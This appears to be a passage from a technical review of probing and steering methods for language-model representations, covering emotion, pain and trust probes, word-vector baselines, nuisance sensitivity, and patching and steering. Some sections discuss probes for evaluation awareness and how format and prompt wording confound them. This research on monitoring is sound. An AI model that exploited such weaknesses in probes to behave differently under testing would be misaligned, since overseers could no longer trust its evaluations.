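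*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used averages like these to re-examine four published claims about what language models represent, two about facts about the world and two about inner states (emotion and pain). For places and historical figures, averaged word vectors explained 42% to 59% of the variance in coordinates and year of death, compared with 88% and 79% for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama 2 7B. Most of the model's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Static vectors for the Wikipedia article on each place or person explained about 80% of the variance.

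### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

The emotion claim comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They work at Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method is a version of the difference of means:

1. They listed 171 emotion words and 100 story topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence.
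2. Claude wrote 12 short stories for every combination of emotion and topic, or about 205,000 in total. The prompt forbade it to use the emotion word or any direct synonym.
3. They ran the stories through Claude and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. For each emotion, they averaged these activations over its stories and subtracted the mean across all emotions.
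5. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which those activations varied (enough to cover half the variance) and removed these directions from the emotion vectors.

Computing v − (v·u)u removes the component of a vector v along a direction u of length 1. Ordinary variation between neutral texts then has less effect on the emotion score.

Every topic occurs with every emotion, so a probe can't recognise the calm stories by their subject. But the words for reactions and circumstances still differ between emotions, because Claude was prompted to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue and situation. Anthropic published five of its calm stories, and four of them use "steady" or "even" (or "evenly") to describe someone's manner or movements. In two of the five stories about surprise, someone's jaw "went slack". In one of the desperate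 stories, a man has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest.

The ban on synonyms was also imperfectly enforced. One of the published happy stories describes a laugh as "surprised and delighted", and "delighted" is on the list of 171 emotions. But even perfect enforcement wouldn't have solved the problem. People learn to associate sweaty palms with nervousness partly because the two often occur together in life and in writing, and a static embedding captures the association found in writing. A story with no such associations would hardly convey the emotion to a reader.

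### Emotion and pain without a language model

Anthropic did not release the full set of stories, so Barenholtz used a smaller collection that someone else generated from the same prompt. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote these stories, which cover 12 emotions and as many topics as Anthropic's set. Of the 1,300 generated texts, 493 were removed, nearly all because they named an emotion, leaving 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. Barenholtz followed Anthropic's method but used averaged word vectors instead of activations, then tested the directions on 188 stories about 25 topics not used to fit them.

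Three sets of static vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. When the method was used to choose one of the 12 emotions for each story, it was right for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion.

Barenholtz also built directions from the emotion words alone, without stories, much as in the "nervous" and "calm" example above. These directions reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 and picked the right emotion 28% to 33% of the time. He concludes that the emotion words' own vectors reproduce most of the result. That is fair for AUC, where they achieve 75% to 80% of the story directions' gain over chance, but they achieve only 54% to 62% of the gain in picking the right emotion.

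Qwen's stories might be unusually full of stock phrases, which would help a method based on words, so Barenholtz also tested GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people have labelled with 27 emotions. The average AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. When he removed every comment containing any of 244 emotion words and related words, about a quarter of the data, the AUC fell by only about 0.01. So the emotion words themselves contribute little, even in text whose writers were free to use them.

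The pain claim comes from *The Pain Axis* (2026), in which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg examined 25 open models. Their main set has 200 sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls that describe fear, other negative emotions, bad events in the world, neutral situations or painless bodily sensations. To get the pain direction, they took the difference between the two halves' means and removed the main directions of variation among the controls.

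| Method | AUC, main set | AUC, a more formulaic set |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and other surface features | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Averaged static vectors | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| 25 language models | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

Static vectors close about half of the gap between the surface features and the language models. An independent review was therefore premature in concluding that words could not explain the separation, since it had tested only the surface features.

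Static vectors also reproduced evidence that the direction was specific to pain. In the language models, the pain direction had an average cosine of only 0.12 with the fear direction. But the controls include sentences about fear, and subtracting them pushes the pain direction away from fear, as Tagliabue and colleagues noted in a later version of their paper. When they built both directions against neutral sentences, the cosine rose to 0.58. The static vectors gave similar results, with cosines of −0.01 to 0.05 using the original controls and 0.54 to 0.61 using neutral sentences. The apparent independence of pain and fear came mostly from the choice of comparison sentences.

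### Where the language models still do better

The language models scored higher than the static vectors on both sets of pain sentences, although their scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many layers. The models were also better at distinguishing pain from intensity. The static pain direction from the main set separated pain sentences from sentences about intensely positive experiences with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71, while Tagliabue and colleagues report that all 25 models separated the two. Pain and sadness also overlapped more in the models, with a cosine of 0.38 compared with 0.10 to 0.19 in the static vectors. Averaged word vectors therefore don't explain all of the pain results.

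It is harder to say how much the language model adds for emotion, because Barenholtz gives no language-model score for the 709 stories. Those stories also aren't the ones Anthropic used to build its vectors. A larger comparison is now feasible because *emo-qwen*, by apathyofthestars, offers 205,140 stories for replicating the work on Qwen3.5-27B. Testing the static vectors and the language model on the same held-out topics would show how much the language model adds.

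When static vectors do about as well as a probe on Claude, the probe's accuracy can't show whether it relies on word associations, because two methods can reach similar accuracy in different ways. Barenholtz makes this point and doesn't claim that language models lack richer representations. Even a probe that beats static vectors doesn't establish that the model has a concept of pain, because a language model can learn far subtler word associations than one fixed vector per word can capture.

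Some of Anthropic's other evidence is much harder to explain with word statistics. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that differ only in a number, such as one in which a user says they have just taken a certain amount of Tylenol for back pain. According to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), activation along the "afraid" vector rose as the dose became life-threatening, and activation along the "calm" vector fell. The number 8,000 is alarming as a dose in milligrams but harmless as a count of steps, so the model has to combine it with the rest of the sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that steering with emotion vectors changed Claude's behaviour, which is causal evidence that comparisons of decoding accuracy can't address.

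### A text-only baseline for trust

Yeo and colleagues report no shuffled-label test, control task or text-only classifier in the paper or its appendices. They argue against a purely lexical explanation because trustworthiness was most decodable in the middle-to-late layers. They conclude that the models do not encode it mainly in "early lexical or syntactic representations".

The depth argument fails because the activations were recorded at the final token, which is the same in every prompt. Before the first attention layer, the vector at that position is identical for all 1,400 reviews, so no probe could tell them apart. All information about a review, including which words it contains, has to reach the final token through attention heads. Accuracy could therefore still rise with depth even if the heads gathered only a running average of word vectors. The static-embedding baseline tests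 for this directly, unlike the layer at which accuracy peaks.

The baseline would be easy to run. Researchers would average the static vectors of each review's words, fit a logistic regression on the same 1,120 training reviews and test it on the same 280. They should do the same with word counts and with length alone. The best heads were right for 62% to 67% of the test reviews, not far above the roughly 55% that would come from calling every review "high". If averaged word vectors reached 63%, the evidence for a trust representation in Llama would be a margin of three or four points.

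A margin that small would be undetectable with 280 reviews. Suppose the probe and the baseline gave different answers for a quarter of the reviews. The difference between their accuracies would then have a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.25 / 280) = 0.059

or 5.9 points. Testing on all 1,400 reviews in rotation would reduce this to about 2.6 points. The researchers would also have to choose the head without using the test reviews, since the baseline gets no comparable pick from a thousand candidates.

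Researchers could also test whether the probe and the baseline use the same information. For places and dates, Barenholtz fitted a linear map that predicts a model's activations from static word vectors, subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. As a check, he removed an equal amount of variation in random directions. The same procedure would work for trust. Fitting the map requires no trust ratings, so researchers could fit it on a large collection of unlabelled reviews and save the 1,400 rated ones for the probe. If a probe trained on what was left still predicted the ratings, the model's activations would contain a trust signal beyond what a linear map can recover from averaged word vectors.

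A review's credibility can depend on whether it makes sense as well as on its wording, and the Tylenol prompts suggest a way to test whether a trust probe tracks plausibility. A reviewer might say that she has used her smartphone every day for 2 years, or for 60. The second claim is impossible, but changing one number in a text of 190 tokens barely moves the average of its word vectors. A probe that tracks plausibility should give the 60-year version a lower score, but it should not do the same when a reviewer says that the family's grandfather clock has been running for 60 years.

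## Correlated attributes and prompt wording

Even a probe that clearly beats averaged word vectors may measure a mixture of trustworthiness and something else. Suppose a score T is 1 for trustworthy reviews and 0 for untrustworthy ones, and a nuisance attribute N is 1 for long reviews and 0 for short ones. Compare T with a second score, T + 0.6N:

| Review | T | T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|
| trustworthy, long | 1 | 1.6 |
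| trustworthy, short | 1 | 1 |
| untrustworthy, long | 0 | 0.6 |
| untrustworthy, short | 0 | 0 |

Suppose T is 1 for trustworthy reviews and 0 for untrustworthy ones, and N is 1 for long reviews and 0 for short ones. For any α between 0 and 1, the scores T and T + αN both rank every trustworthy review above every untrustworthy one, so both have an AUC of 1. But padding out a short review raises only the second score. Distinguishing the two therefore requires changing N while holding T fixed and checking whether the score changes. Klein (2026) starts from this argument in *Decodability Is Not Validity*.

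### Editing one attribute at a time

Klein did this for probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models in the trust study, and on Gemma 2 9B. In restaurant reviews, the target was whether the customer liked the service and the nuisance was whether they liked the food. In short biographies, the target was occupation (surgeon or nurse) and the nuisance was gender. Two more settings used short Amazon reviews with negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance was negation ("not", "never") in one and first-person wording ("I", "my") in the other.

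Klein also controlled how often the target and nuisance attributes matched in the training texts. At a setting of 0.5, praise for the food was equally common in reviews that praised the service and reviews that criticized it. At 0.9, food sentiment matched service sentiment in 90% of reviews, whether the service sentiment was positive or negative. Food sentiment alone would then predict service sentiment with 90% accuracy, so a probe may well learn to use it.

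For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes, using seven layers and several versions of the difference of means, logistic regression and a related method. Klein then paired test texts with edited versions in which only the nuisance changed. For the restaurant reviews, crowd workers had already written versions that reversed the opinion of the food. A language model made the other edits. It swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies, removed negations by turning "doesn't work" into "fails", and added first-person wording by turning "Would recommend" into "I would recommend". Two language models then compared each pair with no indication of which text had been edited, and Klein kept only the pairs that both accepted. Additional placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

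The main measure is

nuisance sensitivity = average change in score after the edit / average score gap between the two target classes

A value of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means that the edit moves the score as far as a change of class would. For T + 0.6N it is 0.6. The results below are for a training correlation of 0.9 and include only probes statistically equivalent to the best one, with an AUC within 0.01 of it:

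| Target | Nuisance | Best AUC (Qwen, Gemma) | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| service sentiment | food sentiment | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| surgeon or nurse | gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| negative sentiment | negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| negative sentiment | first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

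Rewriting only what a review said about the food moved Qwen's "service" scores more than halfway to the other class. In the biographies, one probe was over four times as sensitive to gender as another with nearly the same AUC. Placebo edits typically moved scores by only 1% to 6% of the gap between classes.

A higher AUC did not reliably indicate lower sensitivity. The rank correlation between AUC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models. Testing whether a probe responds to its target didn't identify the less sensitive probes either, because all the most accurate restaurant probes responded fully when the edit changed the opinion of the service. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, these probes had convergent validity but differed widely in discriminant validity.

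In the Amazon reviews, the probes' sensitivity to wording came from correlations in their training sample. First-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while negation is much more common in negative ones (64% and 30%). When Klein gave both nuisances the same 0.9 correlation in training, the probes relied on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. If they had picked up the natural association, they should have relied more on negation.

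The restaurant figures come from only 86 accepted edits out of 210, but sensitivities were even higher across all 210, so the filtering didn't create the effect. The negation results are less reliable. Two other language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as faulty, mostly because adding a negation had weakened the opinion (as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary").

### Repairing the probe, and the cost

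Training on texts in which target and nuisance are uncorrelated removes most of the problem. At a correlation of 0.5, the sensitivity of the most accurate probes was within 0.08 of zero in the biographies and both Amazon settings. In the restaurant reviews, it was 0.02 to 0.28 for Qwen. Individual scores there also moved by about a quarter of the class gap, though these shifts partly cancelled out. Klein found that the directions for service and food sentiment were similar, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so balanced training data can't fully separate them.

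The best AUC was also lower with balanced data, at 0.924 instead of 0.966 for Qwen on the restaurant reviews. Part of that drop isn't a real loss, because the 0.966 was measured on test texts with the same 0.9 correlation, where using the food to guess the service raises the AUC.

If researchers can't rebalance the training data, they can choose among probes more carefully. The usual practice is to pick the one with the highest AUC on a development set. Klein also tried picking the one with the highest AUC on conflicting examples, such as reviews that praise the food and criticise the service. A further option was to add probes with the nuisance direction "erased", meaning that Klein estimated how activations differ with the nuisance within each target class and removed those differences before fitting. For Qwen, the sensitivities of the chosen probes were:

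| Target and nuisance | Highest AUC | Best on conflicting examples | Same, with erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| sentiment, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| sentiment, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The method lowered average AUC by at most 0.012 for the ordinary probes and 0.007 for the erased ones. These losses are small, but the method needs a label for the nuisance on every development text, and it protects only against nuisances that someone has thought to label. A score of −N would also rank the conflicting examples perfectly, so the criterion makes sense only alongside ordinary accuracy.

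*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports a more extreme case in Llama 3.1 8B. Like the trust study, it used last-token activations and logistic regression. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers often look for it by training probes to separate benchmark questions from chat requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format. When Devbunova rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them "evaluation". Training a probe on all four combinations of format and context reduced this to 7.2%.

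The retrained probe also recognised every informally worded test item. But those items all came from a single dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that source, which can remain a confound even after another has been balanced.

### When the prompt supplies the contrast

Some researchers avoid these differences by building pairs of prompts that contain the same task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, gets its direction from 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a test and the other as a user's request. Matching removes differences in content, but researchers still have to choose how to word "this is a test".

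Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much prompt wording affects a probe's direction. Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use. One evaluation framing describes a trial that human supervisors are watching, and one ordinary framing describes an agent partway through a job for a user. Noël paired each evaluation framing with each ordinary one, giving 36 pairs, and put identical task text inside both framings. The direction for a pair is the difference between the mean activations under its two framings.

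Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. This average overstates how similar the directions are across wordings, because some of the pairs being compared share a framing. Noël attributes 27% of the variation in the directions to something common to all of them, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the ordinary framing, which implies a cosine of about 0.27 for two directions with no framing in common. The part shared by all 36 directions may well concern being tested, but most of each direction comes from the wording of its framings.

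The wording also affected conclusions about model size. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts into tests and real requests, then checked whether larger models scored higher. When Noël paired one evaluation framing with three different ordinary framings in turn, the correlation between score and size across four Qwen 2.5 models was 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 pairs of framings, it was positive for 21 and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends with size, and both results fall within this range. A correlation across four models is normally too noisy to interpret, but the trend for a given pair of framings was largely the same in each half of the 400 prompts.

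### Why more prompts help

Noël's analysis uses generalizability theory, which Cronbach (of Cronbach and Meehl) and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on choices such as which examiner marks a test. It treats each choice as a source of variance and estimates how much each source contributes. Here the score of a model under one framing pair, on one block of test items, is a sum:

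score = overall mean + model + prompt + item + (model × prompt) + (model × item) + other interactions

A prompt that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't affect a comparison of models, but a model × prompt interaction can change their ranking. Suppose model A scores 0.25 under one prompt and 0.15 under another, while model B scores 0.15 and 0.25. Both average 0.20, but a researcher who uses only one prompt will find that one model scores 0.10 higher than the other.

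Differences between the four Qwen 2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The smallest model ranked first under 11 framing pairs, and the largest under 14. Differences between models accounted for about 3% of the variance in the Qwen3 family and 13% in OLMo-2. In all three families, the model × prompt term was larger than the model term.

The reliability of a comparison between models that uses k prompts and n blocks of items is

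reliability = V(m) / (V(m) + V(mp)/k + V(mi)/n + V(r)/(kn))

where V(m) is the variance between models, V(mp) and V(mi) are the variances of the two interactions, and V(r) is what remains. With V(m) set to 1, values of about 46 for V(mp), 3.4 for V(mi) and 5 for V(r) reproduce Noël's published results for Qwen 2.5. One prompt and one block of items give 1/(1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5) = 0.018, where researchers conventionally want 0.80. An unlimited supply of items removes the last two terms but leaves the 46, so reliability rises only to 1/47 = 0.021. With unlimited prompts and four blocks of items, it rises to 1/(1 + 0.85) = 0.54.

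Adding more items can't average out the effect of a prompt that all the items share. Noël estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about ten prompts for OLMo-2 and about nine for Qwen 2.5. The Qwen 2.5 estimate holds only if the models differ as much as they do in published scores, and Noël measured smaller differences.

Results also depended on procedural details that papers often leave out. Noël tried 12 variants that all fitted one published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. The choice of variant accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

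### How far this applies to natural reviews

Noël's prompts define the two classes, whereas Yeo and colleagues gave every review the same prompt and took the classes from readers' ratings. Subtracting one class mean from the other removes anything that the prompt adds equally to all activations, so the figure of 0.37 doesn't apply to the trust direction. It is more relevant to directions that researchers create with instructions, such as the persona vectors of Ma and colleagues.

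The prompt can still change how a model processes each review, as Miao and Ungar's results for confidence suggest, and this effect doesn't cancel. It matters most when comparing models. Yeo and colleagues describe Qwen's trust signal as weaker than those of Llama and Mistral, but results from a single prompt can't show whether Qwen's signal is weaker in general or only with that wording.

The finding that more items don't help is also unlikely to hold for reviews. In Noël's design, a single task gave almost the same direction as all tasks together (a cosine of 0.99), because only the framing differed within a pair. When Noël repeated the check on another study's contrast set, whose items vary in wording, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.14, while directions from two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.93 with each other. Reviews vary far more than either set of prompts, so finding a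 trust direction requires many reviews and several prompts.

Klein's results apply more directly because three of the four settings use customer reviews. Klein averaged activations over the whole text, but a check on Qwen with last-token activations, as in the trust study, gave a similar pattern. In that check, sensitivity to gender reached 0.74 in the biographies.

The trust probes are also much less accurate than Klein's, so a correlated attribute could more easily explain their success. A probe that detected only an attribute matching the trust label in two thirds of the test reviews would be as accurate as the best heads in Llama and Mistral.

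### Plausible nuisances in product reviews

Sentiment is the most obvious attribute that might correlate with trust. If the readers of PEACE-Reviews found favourable accounts more believable than unfavourable ones, or the reverse, a sentiment probe would predict trust. Length is another, since Yeo and Jaidka report texts of 68 to 1,821 tokens. Fluency and specific detail could also matter. *Insights Into the Impact of Online Physician Reviews on Patients' Decision Making*, a randomised experiment, includes hypotheses about how a factual style affects a reviewer's perceived trustworthiness.

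The invented sentences below show an edit for each nuisance. In a real review, the sentiment edit would have to cover the whole text.

| Nuisance | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | I am happy with the sound after two weeks of daily use. | I am unhappy with the sound after two weeks of daily use. |
| Length | The battery lasts nine hours. | When I use the laptop, the battery that it has lasts for nine hours. |
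| Fluency | The repair took three weeks and the screen still flickers. | The repiar took three weeks and the screan still flickers. |
| Specific detail | The zip broke after 19 days. | The zip broke after a while. |

Klein's test requires edits that leave the target unchanged, but some of these edits probably change how trustworthy a review seems. Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed this for spelling in *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*. They had 100 people rate the trustworthiness of short posts about multiple sclerosis from 0 to 100, and randomly varied the number of misspelled words. Two errors lowered the average rating by 5.9 points, and five lowered it by 13.5, nearly half the 28.6-point gap between the most and least trusted posts.

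A good probe for perceived trustworthiness should respond to misspellings about as much as readers do, because their effect on readers is part of the construct. Misspellings would be a pure nuisance variable only if the probe were meant to measure whether a reviewer deserves to be believed, which the ratings in PEACE-Reviews don't measure.

### A proposed discriminant test for trust

The following test is a proposal, not a finding. Yeo and colleagues report neither edited reviews nor alternative prompts.

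1. Measure the four nuisances in all 1,400 reviews and calculate how each relates to the trust ratings. For sentiment, use the writer's own rating of how pleasant the experience was rather than the readers' estimates, since a generous reader could have rated both pleasantness and trustworthiness higher.
2. Write about ten prompts. Some should ask about trustworthiness in different words, and others should ask an unrelated question.
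3. Fit a separate probe under each prompt, and choose its layer using different writers. Include probes with the nuisances erased, and check accuracy on conflicting examples, such as short reviews that readers trusted if trusted reviews are usually long.
4. Take about 100 reviews by writers not used so far and make six edited versions of each. Four change one nuisance each, one is a placebo, and one changes the target, for instance by turning "I have used this drill every weekend since May" into "I have not used this drill yet".
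5. Ask new readers to rate the originals and the edited versions, with nobody seeing two versions of the same review.

For each edit, the result to report is

excess sensitivity = (change in probe score / probe score gap) − (change in readers' rating / rating gap)

Both gaps are differences between the high-trust and low-trust originals. If five misspellings lower readers' ratings by 20% of the ratings gap and the probe's score by 50% of the score gap, the excess is −0.3, which means the probe is more sensitive to spelling than readers are.

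To pass, a probe would need an excess close to zero for all four nuisances and the placebo. The researchers should set the tolerance in advance, at 0.2 for example, and require the whole margin of error to lie within it. The probe's score would also have to fall with the readers' ratings after the target edit, because a probe whose score never changed could pass the other checks whenever the ratings didn't change either. The result should hold for most of the prompts that ask about trust. If it held only for those prompts, the probe might still be valid, but it would measure a judgement that the model makes when asked.

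The readers would be the main expense. If ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, measuring an average change to within 0.1 points takes about 770 ratings per version. With 96 reviews, that means eight readers per review in each version, and about 5,400 ratings across all seven versions.

The weakness of the current probes is a harder problem. An accuracy of 66.5% corresponds to a gap between classes of about 0.85 standard deviations, compared with about 2.6 for Klein's best restaurant probe on Qwen. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would therefore be 35% of the gap for trust but 12% for the restaurant probe. Klein left weak probes out of the analysis because the ratio of shift to gap becomes unstable when the gap is small. Researchers should also report the shifts in standard deviations, and may need more accurate probes to get a clear answer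 from the test.

Balancing the training data would be difficult too. Two classes of trust and two levels of each of the four nuisances make 32 combinations, with an average of only 44 reviews each, and the rare combinations would have far fewer. Li and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't need balanced data. A language model rewrites each text to remove the construct and keep everything else, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten text's score from the original's. That might work for gratitude, where the rewrite can drop the thanks. For trustworthiness, the rewrite would have to give readers no reason to believe or doubt the writer while keeping everything else the same.

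## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A trust probe that passed the discriminant test would track what readers find trustworthy, but the model might not use the probe's direction when it answers. To test this, researchers have to change the activations along that direction while the model runs and see whether its output changes.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Suppose the last-token activation at some layer is (1, 1) for every review that readers trust and (−1, −1) for every review they distrust. The later layers compute the output based only on the first entry, giving "high" if it is above zero. A probe with w = (0, 1) labels every review correctly using only the second entry, which has no effect on the output.

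Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs a source text, saves the activation ĥ at a given layer and token, then runs a target text and makes the replacement

h ← ĥ

before the remaining layers continue. In the example, patching a trusted review's activation into the run of a distrusted one changes the answer to "high". This shows that the later layers act on something at that site, which a probe can't show. But the patch replaces both entries at once, so it doesn't reveal which one mattered.

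Ablation removes information and checks whether the output changes. The crudest version sets a whole activation to zero. Directional ablation removes only the component along a vector u of length 1:

h ← h − (u·h)u

Ablating u = (0, 1) changes a trusted review's activation to (1, 0), and the model still answers "high". Ablating u = (1, 0) changes the activation to (0, 1), and the model answers "low" for every review. Ablation therefore tests whether the model needs a direction. A weak effect doesn't rule out that the model uses the direction, because it may have another way to reach the same answer. Ablation can also have a strong effect only because it disrupts later layers, if the altered activation is unlike anything they normally receive.

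Steering adds a multiple of a vector:

h ← h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Adding 2 × (1, 0) to a distrusted review's activation gives (1, −1) and changes the answer to "high". Adding 2 × (0, 1) instead gives (−1, 1), which the probe labels trustworthy, but the model still answers "low". Steering tests whether moving the activation along a direction is enough to change the output. It can be enough even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction.

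### Where models settle on an emotion

Tak and colleagues used all three methods to study how models name the emotion in a short description of an event. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on crowd-enVENT vignettes that each model had labelled correctly.

Linear probes at the last token improved up to the middle layers and then levelled off, at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. A nonlinear probe did considerably better in the early layers but levelled off at about the same layer, so the early layers contain some information about emotion in a form that a linear probe misses.

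The patching experiment paired vignettes with different emotions and copied last-token activations from one to the other. A patch counted as successful only if the model then named the source vignette's emotion. The experiment replaced activations in five neighbouring layers at a time because smaller changes tended not to alter larger models' answers.

Patching the residual stream had no effect in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, but from about layer 10 onwards it usually transferred the emotion. Success in the last layers is expected, because the model computes its next word from the residual stream at the last token. Patching the attention or feed-forward outputs is more informative because it replaces only what those layers add. These patches worked only in the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, attention patches worked in layers 9 to 11, and feed-forward patches worked slightly later. Tak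 and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers move emotional information from the vignette to the last token, where the feed-forward units process it.

Ablating the attention output at layer 10 clearly reduced accuracy, whether the researchers replaced it with zeros or with a random vector of the same length. In later layers, ablating it at every token made little difference. Layer 9 was the first at which the attention heads at the last token attended mainly to emotionally important words. The probing and patching results held when the researchers changed the wording of the prompt or the number of examples in it.

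As a control, they asked the model for the first word of the vignette instead of its emotion. Patching then worked best in the final layers, so the model doesn't determine every kind of answer in the middle layers. But copying a word is very different from judging a situation. A closer control would be to ask the model for another judgement about the same vignettes, such as whether the event happened at work. If patching worked best in the middle layers for that question too, those layers would not be specific to emotion.

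A patch also carries everything else that differs between two vignettes. It may transfer a representation of the emotion, or only the word the model is about to write. The patching results therefore locate a process, but they don't identify a direction for any emotion.

### Changing emotions through appraisals

Tak and colleagues fitted linear probes to find directions for emotions and appraisals in Llama 3.2 1B. Two of the appraisals were pleasantness and other-agency, the sense that someone else was responsible for the event. The person who wrote "A housemate came at me with a knife" rated the event 1 out of 5 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency. Someone who had baked a strawberry cobbler gave the opposite ratings.

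The cosines between the appraisal and emotion directions were psychologically plausible at every layer. They were largest in the early layers and fell to almost zero by the last one. Tak and colleagues conclude that appraisals provide a foundation for representing emotions, and that the two representations separate in later layers. However, the appraisal probes worked poorly in the early layers, where the cosines were largest. Some of the early similarity may come from vocabulary, since descriptions of pleasant and joyful events share many words.

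For steering, they wanted to change one appraisal without changing the others. If v is the direction for other-agency and P is the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by all the other appraisal directions, the part unique to other-agency is

z = (I − P)v

Suppose other-agency has the direction (1, −1) and pleasantness has (0, 1). Steering with (1, −1) would also lower the pleasantness score. Removing the part along (0, 1) leaves z = (1, 0), which raises the other-agency score and doesn't change the pleasantness score. Tak and colleagues scaled z to length 1 and added β times the result to the residual stream. At layer 9, the model's answers shifted as follows:

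| Change to the appraisals | Emotions named more often |
|---|---|
| Raise other-agency | anger |
| Lower other-agency | guilt |
| Raise pleasantness | joy, pride |
| Lower pleasantness | sadness, guilt, anger |
| Raise pleasantness, lower other-agency | pride, with no joy |
| Lower pleasantness, raise other-agency | anger |

These shifts match appraisal theory well. The theory links anger to blaming someone else for a bad event, and pride to being responsible for a good one. The same intervention in early layers gave implausible results. For example, raising pleasantness reduced joy and pride. In late layers, the intervention had much less effect.

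Tak and colleagues caution that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals. In either case, the model would not infer the emotion by first appraising the situation.

Correlated directions could produce this result. The researchers removed the other appraisals from z but not the emotions. If z for other-agency has a positive dot product with the anger direction, adding it raises the anger score directly, even if the model never infers anger from blame. Steering lost its effect in the late layers, where the appraisal and emotion directions were nearly at right angles, which fits this explanation. Removing the emotion directions from z as well would test it. If raising other-agency at layer 9 still increased anger, the later layers would have to be producing the anger from the altered activation.

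### Vectors trained to change trust

TRUSTMI tests a different kind of trust, the assistant's reliance on its user. Lasnier and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message and two possible replies. Both replies do what the user asked, but only one relies on a claim that the assistant can't check. Three of their examples, one for each of Mayer's factors, show how small the difference can be:

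- **Ability:** A user wants the command for overwriting a shared copy of some code and says that the other volunteers know to delete their own copies. The trusting reply gives a command that always overwrites. The distrustful reply gives a version that stops if anyone has added new work.
- **Benevolence:** A user wants a reference letter for someone he mentored, who he says handled money honestly. The trusting reply offers to mention this honesty, while the distrustful one offers to mention only experience with the money.
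- **Integrity:** A user rejects the assistant's figure of 13 newton-metres for tightening a car's bolts and says the manufacturer has emailed a new figure of 18. The trusting reply accepts 18. The distrustful one recommends 18 only if the updated sheet confirms it.

Distrust here is therefore distinct from refusal. Trusting and distrustful replies also have similar average lengths, at 165 and 174 words respectively. In a manual check of 60 pairs, human judgement matched the intended label 88% of the time.

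The researchers then trained steering vectors with the model's weights frozen, using a method called bi-directional preference optimisation. Let π₀ be the probability that the unsteered model assigns to a reply and π₊ the probability after adding the vectors. For a trusting reply T and a distrustful reply D, define

m = log[π₊(T)/π₀(T)] − log[π₊(D)/π₀(D)]

Training minimises −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function and β = 0.5. If the vectors double the probability of T and halve that of D, m = 1.39 and the loss is 0.41. If they have no effect, m = 0 and the loss is 0.69. On a random half of the training steps, the researchers instead subtract the vectors and reward the distrustful reply.

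This loss also falls when both replies become less likely, as long as D's probability falls more than T's. Lasnier and colleagues therefore added a term in most runs that rewards a high probability for T itself.

Lasnier and colleagues fitted these vectors to change what the model writes, not to predict labels, so the vectors are not probes. The objective does not require activations in an ordinary conversation to lie further along the vectors when the model relies on its user, so the vectors could control trust effectively even if the model's own activations hardly varied along them.

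Lasnier and colleagues trained on 1,800 conversations and tested on the other 200, using two models from each of the Qwen 3.5, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They learned two sets of vectors, each with one vector per layer. One set applies to the user's last message and the other to the assistant's reply as the model writes it. A judge model compared steered replies with unsteered ones. In all six models, both sets made replies more trusting when added and less trusting when subtracted. The judge's verdicts matched human judgement on 78% of 60 comparisons, so the measure is noisy, but the effects were large.

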